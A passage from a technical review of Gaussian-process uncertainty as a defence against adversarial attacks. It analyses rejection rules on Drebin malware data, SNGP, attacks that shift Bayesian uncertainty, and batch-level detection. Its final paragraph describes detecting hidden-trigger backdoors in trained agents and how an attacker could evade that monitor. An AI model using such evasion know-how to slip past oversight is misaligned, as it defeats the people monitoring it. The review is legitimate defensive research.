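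This conclusion depends heavily on the rejection rule. In the theory, the classifier rejects an input when the absolute value of the mean is below the threshold ρ. In the experiment, it rejected an input only if the mean was exactly zero. With an RBF kernel, the mean can approach zero but equals it only if positive and negative contributions cancel. Otherwise, the classifier rejects an input only when the computer rounds a tiny mean to zero.

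The lengthscale determines whether rounding ever happens. The features in the Drebin data on Android malware are binary, so the squared distance between two apps is the number of features in which they differ. The table gives the resulting similarity for the two lengthscales in the experiment.

| Features that differ | Similarity, l = 0.5 | Similarity, l = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
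| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.06 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.000001 |

At the short lengthscale, an app that differs from every training app in 20 features has a mean so small that the computed class probability is exactly one half. At the long lengthscale, the app would have to differ in about 260 features. The theory's rule is far stricter. With ρ = 0.7 and l = 0.5, an app that differs from a training app in a single feature is already outside that app's ball, so the secure classifier would classify only exact copies of its training apps.

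#### The cost on Drebin

Even the weak rejection rule cut the short-lengthscale classifier's accuracy on unaltered Drebin apps from 94% to 54.4%, while the long-lengthscale classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.8%.

Grosse and colleagues do not explain how they scored unaltered inputs that the classifier rejected. If they counted each rejection as an error, the classifier rejected at least 40% of unaltered apps. If they scored only the apps it answered, it must have rejected at least 87% of all unaltered apps and been right on barely half of the rest, given that its overall accuracy without rejection was 94%. Most of that original accuracy would then have come from a default class that happened to be correct.

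Neither way of scoring explains all of the results. On spam with a long lengthscale, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.7% with rejection, which cannot happen if rejections count as errors. On the photographed 9s and 1s with a lengthscale of 16, it fell from 87.6% to 83.8%, although the rule should almost never reject anything there. The accuracies with and without rejection may therefore come from different test samples or training runs. But these other differences are at most 3.8 percentage points, so different samples or runs can hardly explain the drop of almost 40 points on Drebin.

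A security gain that depends on refusing this many ordinary apps has little practical value. In the experiment, the gain against attacks is reported separately from the loss on unaltered data, which makes rejection at short lengthscales look better than it is.

#### Why long lengthscales leave little to reject

With a long lengthscale, no image can be far from the data. Two images of 784 pixels are at most 28 apart, which is 3.5 lengthscales when l = 8, and the similarity at that distance is 0.002. The photographed digits have 3,072 brightness values and are at most 55 apart, which is also about 3.5 lengthscales when l = 16. The similarity cannot round to zero at these distances, so the experiment's rule had almost nothing to reject.

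A stricter threshold would not necessarily solve the problem, because a classifier with a long lengthscale can remain confident far from its training points, as in the two crescents of Grosse and colleagues. With training labels of +1 at 0 and −1 at 2, any reasonable threshold on the mean or the variance rejects an input at 5 when l = 1. When l = 3, the mean at 5 is −1.8 and the variance is 0.48. A threshold of 0.7 on the mean and the matching limit of 0.51 on the variance both accept the input, even though it is three units from the nearest training point and its similarity to that point is below 0.7.

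So there is reason to expect rejection to stop fewer attacks at long lengthscales, but the experiment does not measure how many fewer. A fairer test would set a separate threshold for each classifier so that both rejected the same share of unaltered inputs, such as 5%, and then compare how many attacks got through.

### Gaussian process layers in neural networks

Most recent work applies these ideas to neural networks, often by putting a Gaussian process on top of one. The best-known design is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also limits how far each earlier layer can stretch distances, so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the features that the last layer receives. Researchers call the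 resulting uncertainty distance-aware. An SNGP prediction needs little more computation than an ordinary one.

The quality of this uncertainty depends on the features. In a benchmark in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), the uncertainty of one SNGP variant correlated at 0.65 with the error it was supposed to track. The correlation was 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not limit the stretching. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques, and found that its uncertainty was higher for images from other data sets than for the kind it was trained on.

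None of these tests involved an attacker. The 2017 tests of Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid network did, but the attacks did not target the network's uncertainty.

Distance-awareness may be the wrong property for detecting small attacks. If the network limits how much it stretches distances, a slightly altered image stays close to the original in the last layer's features, and the variance there hardly changes. This may make the label harder to flip, but if it does flip, the variance is little help in detecting the attack. Sournac and colleagues also note that detectors based on distances between a network's internal representations can become unreliable under attack.

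### Attacks on Bayesian uncertainty since 2025

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a model's uncertainty directly. Their method can push any average over the model's predictions, including the class probabilities that determine how uncertain it appears, towards a target the attacker chooses. It needs only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so it works on models whose predictions have no closed-form expression.

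Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and also showed it the letters A to J, which it should have rejected. Before the attack, its uncertainty separated the two groups well. They then changed each image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, which is about 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly. The network became so uncertain about digits that its uncertainty was nearly useless for finding letters. A separate attack made it almost as certain about letters as about ordinary digits. They also simulated a user who kept only the most certain answers on a test set of half digits and half letters. Accuracy fell sharply however few answers the user kept.

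Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. One possible reason is that moving an input away from the data in almost any direction raises a Gaussian process's variance, while lowering the variance requires moving towards particular training points. In a two-feature regression with ten data points, most of the attacks that Arce and colleagues designed to raise uncertainty did move inputs away from the data. Attacks that raise uncertainty cause the forced rejections discussed earlier, while lowering a letter's uncertainty gets a wrong answer accepted.

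The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so these results may not apply to the same degree in larger models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also tested attacks on uncertainty and found that a plain Bayesian network was easily misled on handwritten digits, while one trained on a mixture of attacks was harder to mislead.

Attacks can reduce a model's uncertainty even when they aren't designed to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, by changing each pixel by at most 1/255. On most of 16 data sets, the attacks made the model both less accurate and more certain. A threshold that rejects uncertain inputs would therefore have been more likely to accept the attacked images. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using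 MC Dropout* (2025), by contrast, uncertainty rose markedly when similar attacks caused a landmine classifier to make errors. That test used only a few sample images and measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and comparing the answers.

#### Looking at many inputs together

Uncertainty has been more useful for detecting an attack in progress than for judging single inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of ordinary ones. It measures how widely the network's features spread in each set and how they respond to random noise. It then shuffles the two sets together many times, recomputing the difference each time, to test whether the original difference is too large to be chance. This lets the user choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

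The method detected nearly every attacked batch when the attacks changed each pixel by up to 4/255, even in batches of only ten inputs. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an attack designed to evade it. An older test that compares only the average features depended much more on batch size, detecting 91% of attacked batches of 100 inputs but 59% of batches of 20.

Flagging a batch does not identify which inputs the attacker altered, and a harmless change in the data, such as one caused by a new camera, can also get a batch flagged. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which at least 20% of the inputs were attacks. An attacker who needs only one misclassified input to be accepted can hide it among thousands of ordinary inputs, which keeps the share of attacks far below 20%.

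*PolicyGuard* (2026) again judges single events, using the variance of a Gaussian process to find steps at which a hidden trigger has taken over a trained agent. The method relies on the Gaussian process having learned normal behaviour and on the triggered behaviour being unusual. An attacker who could make the triggered behaviour resemble normal behaviour would weaken the signal, as the high-confidence, low-uncertainty attack does for classifiers.
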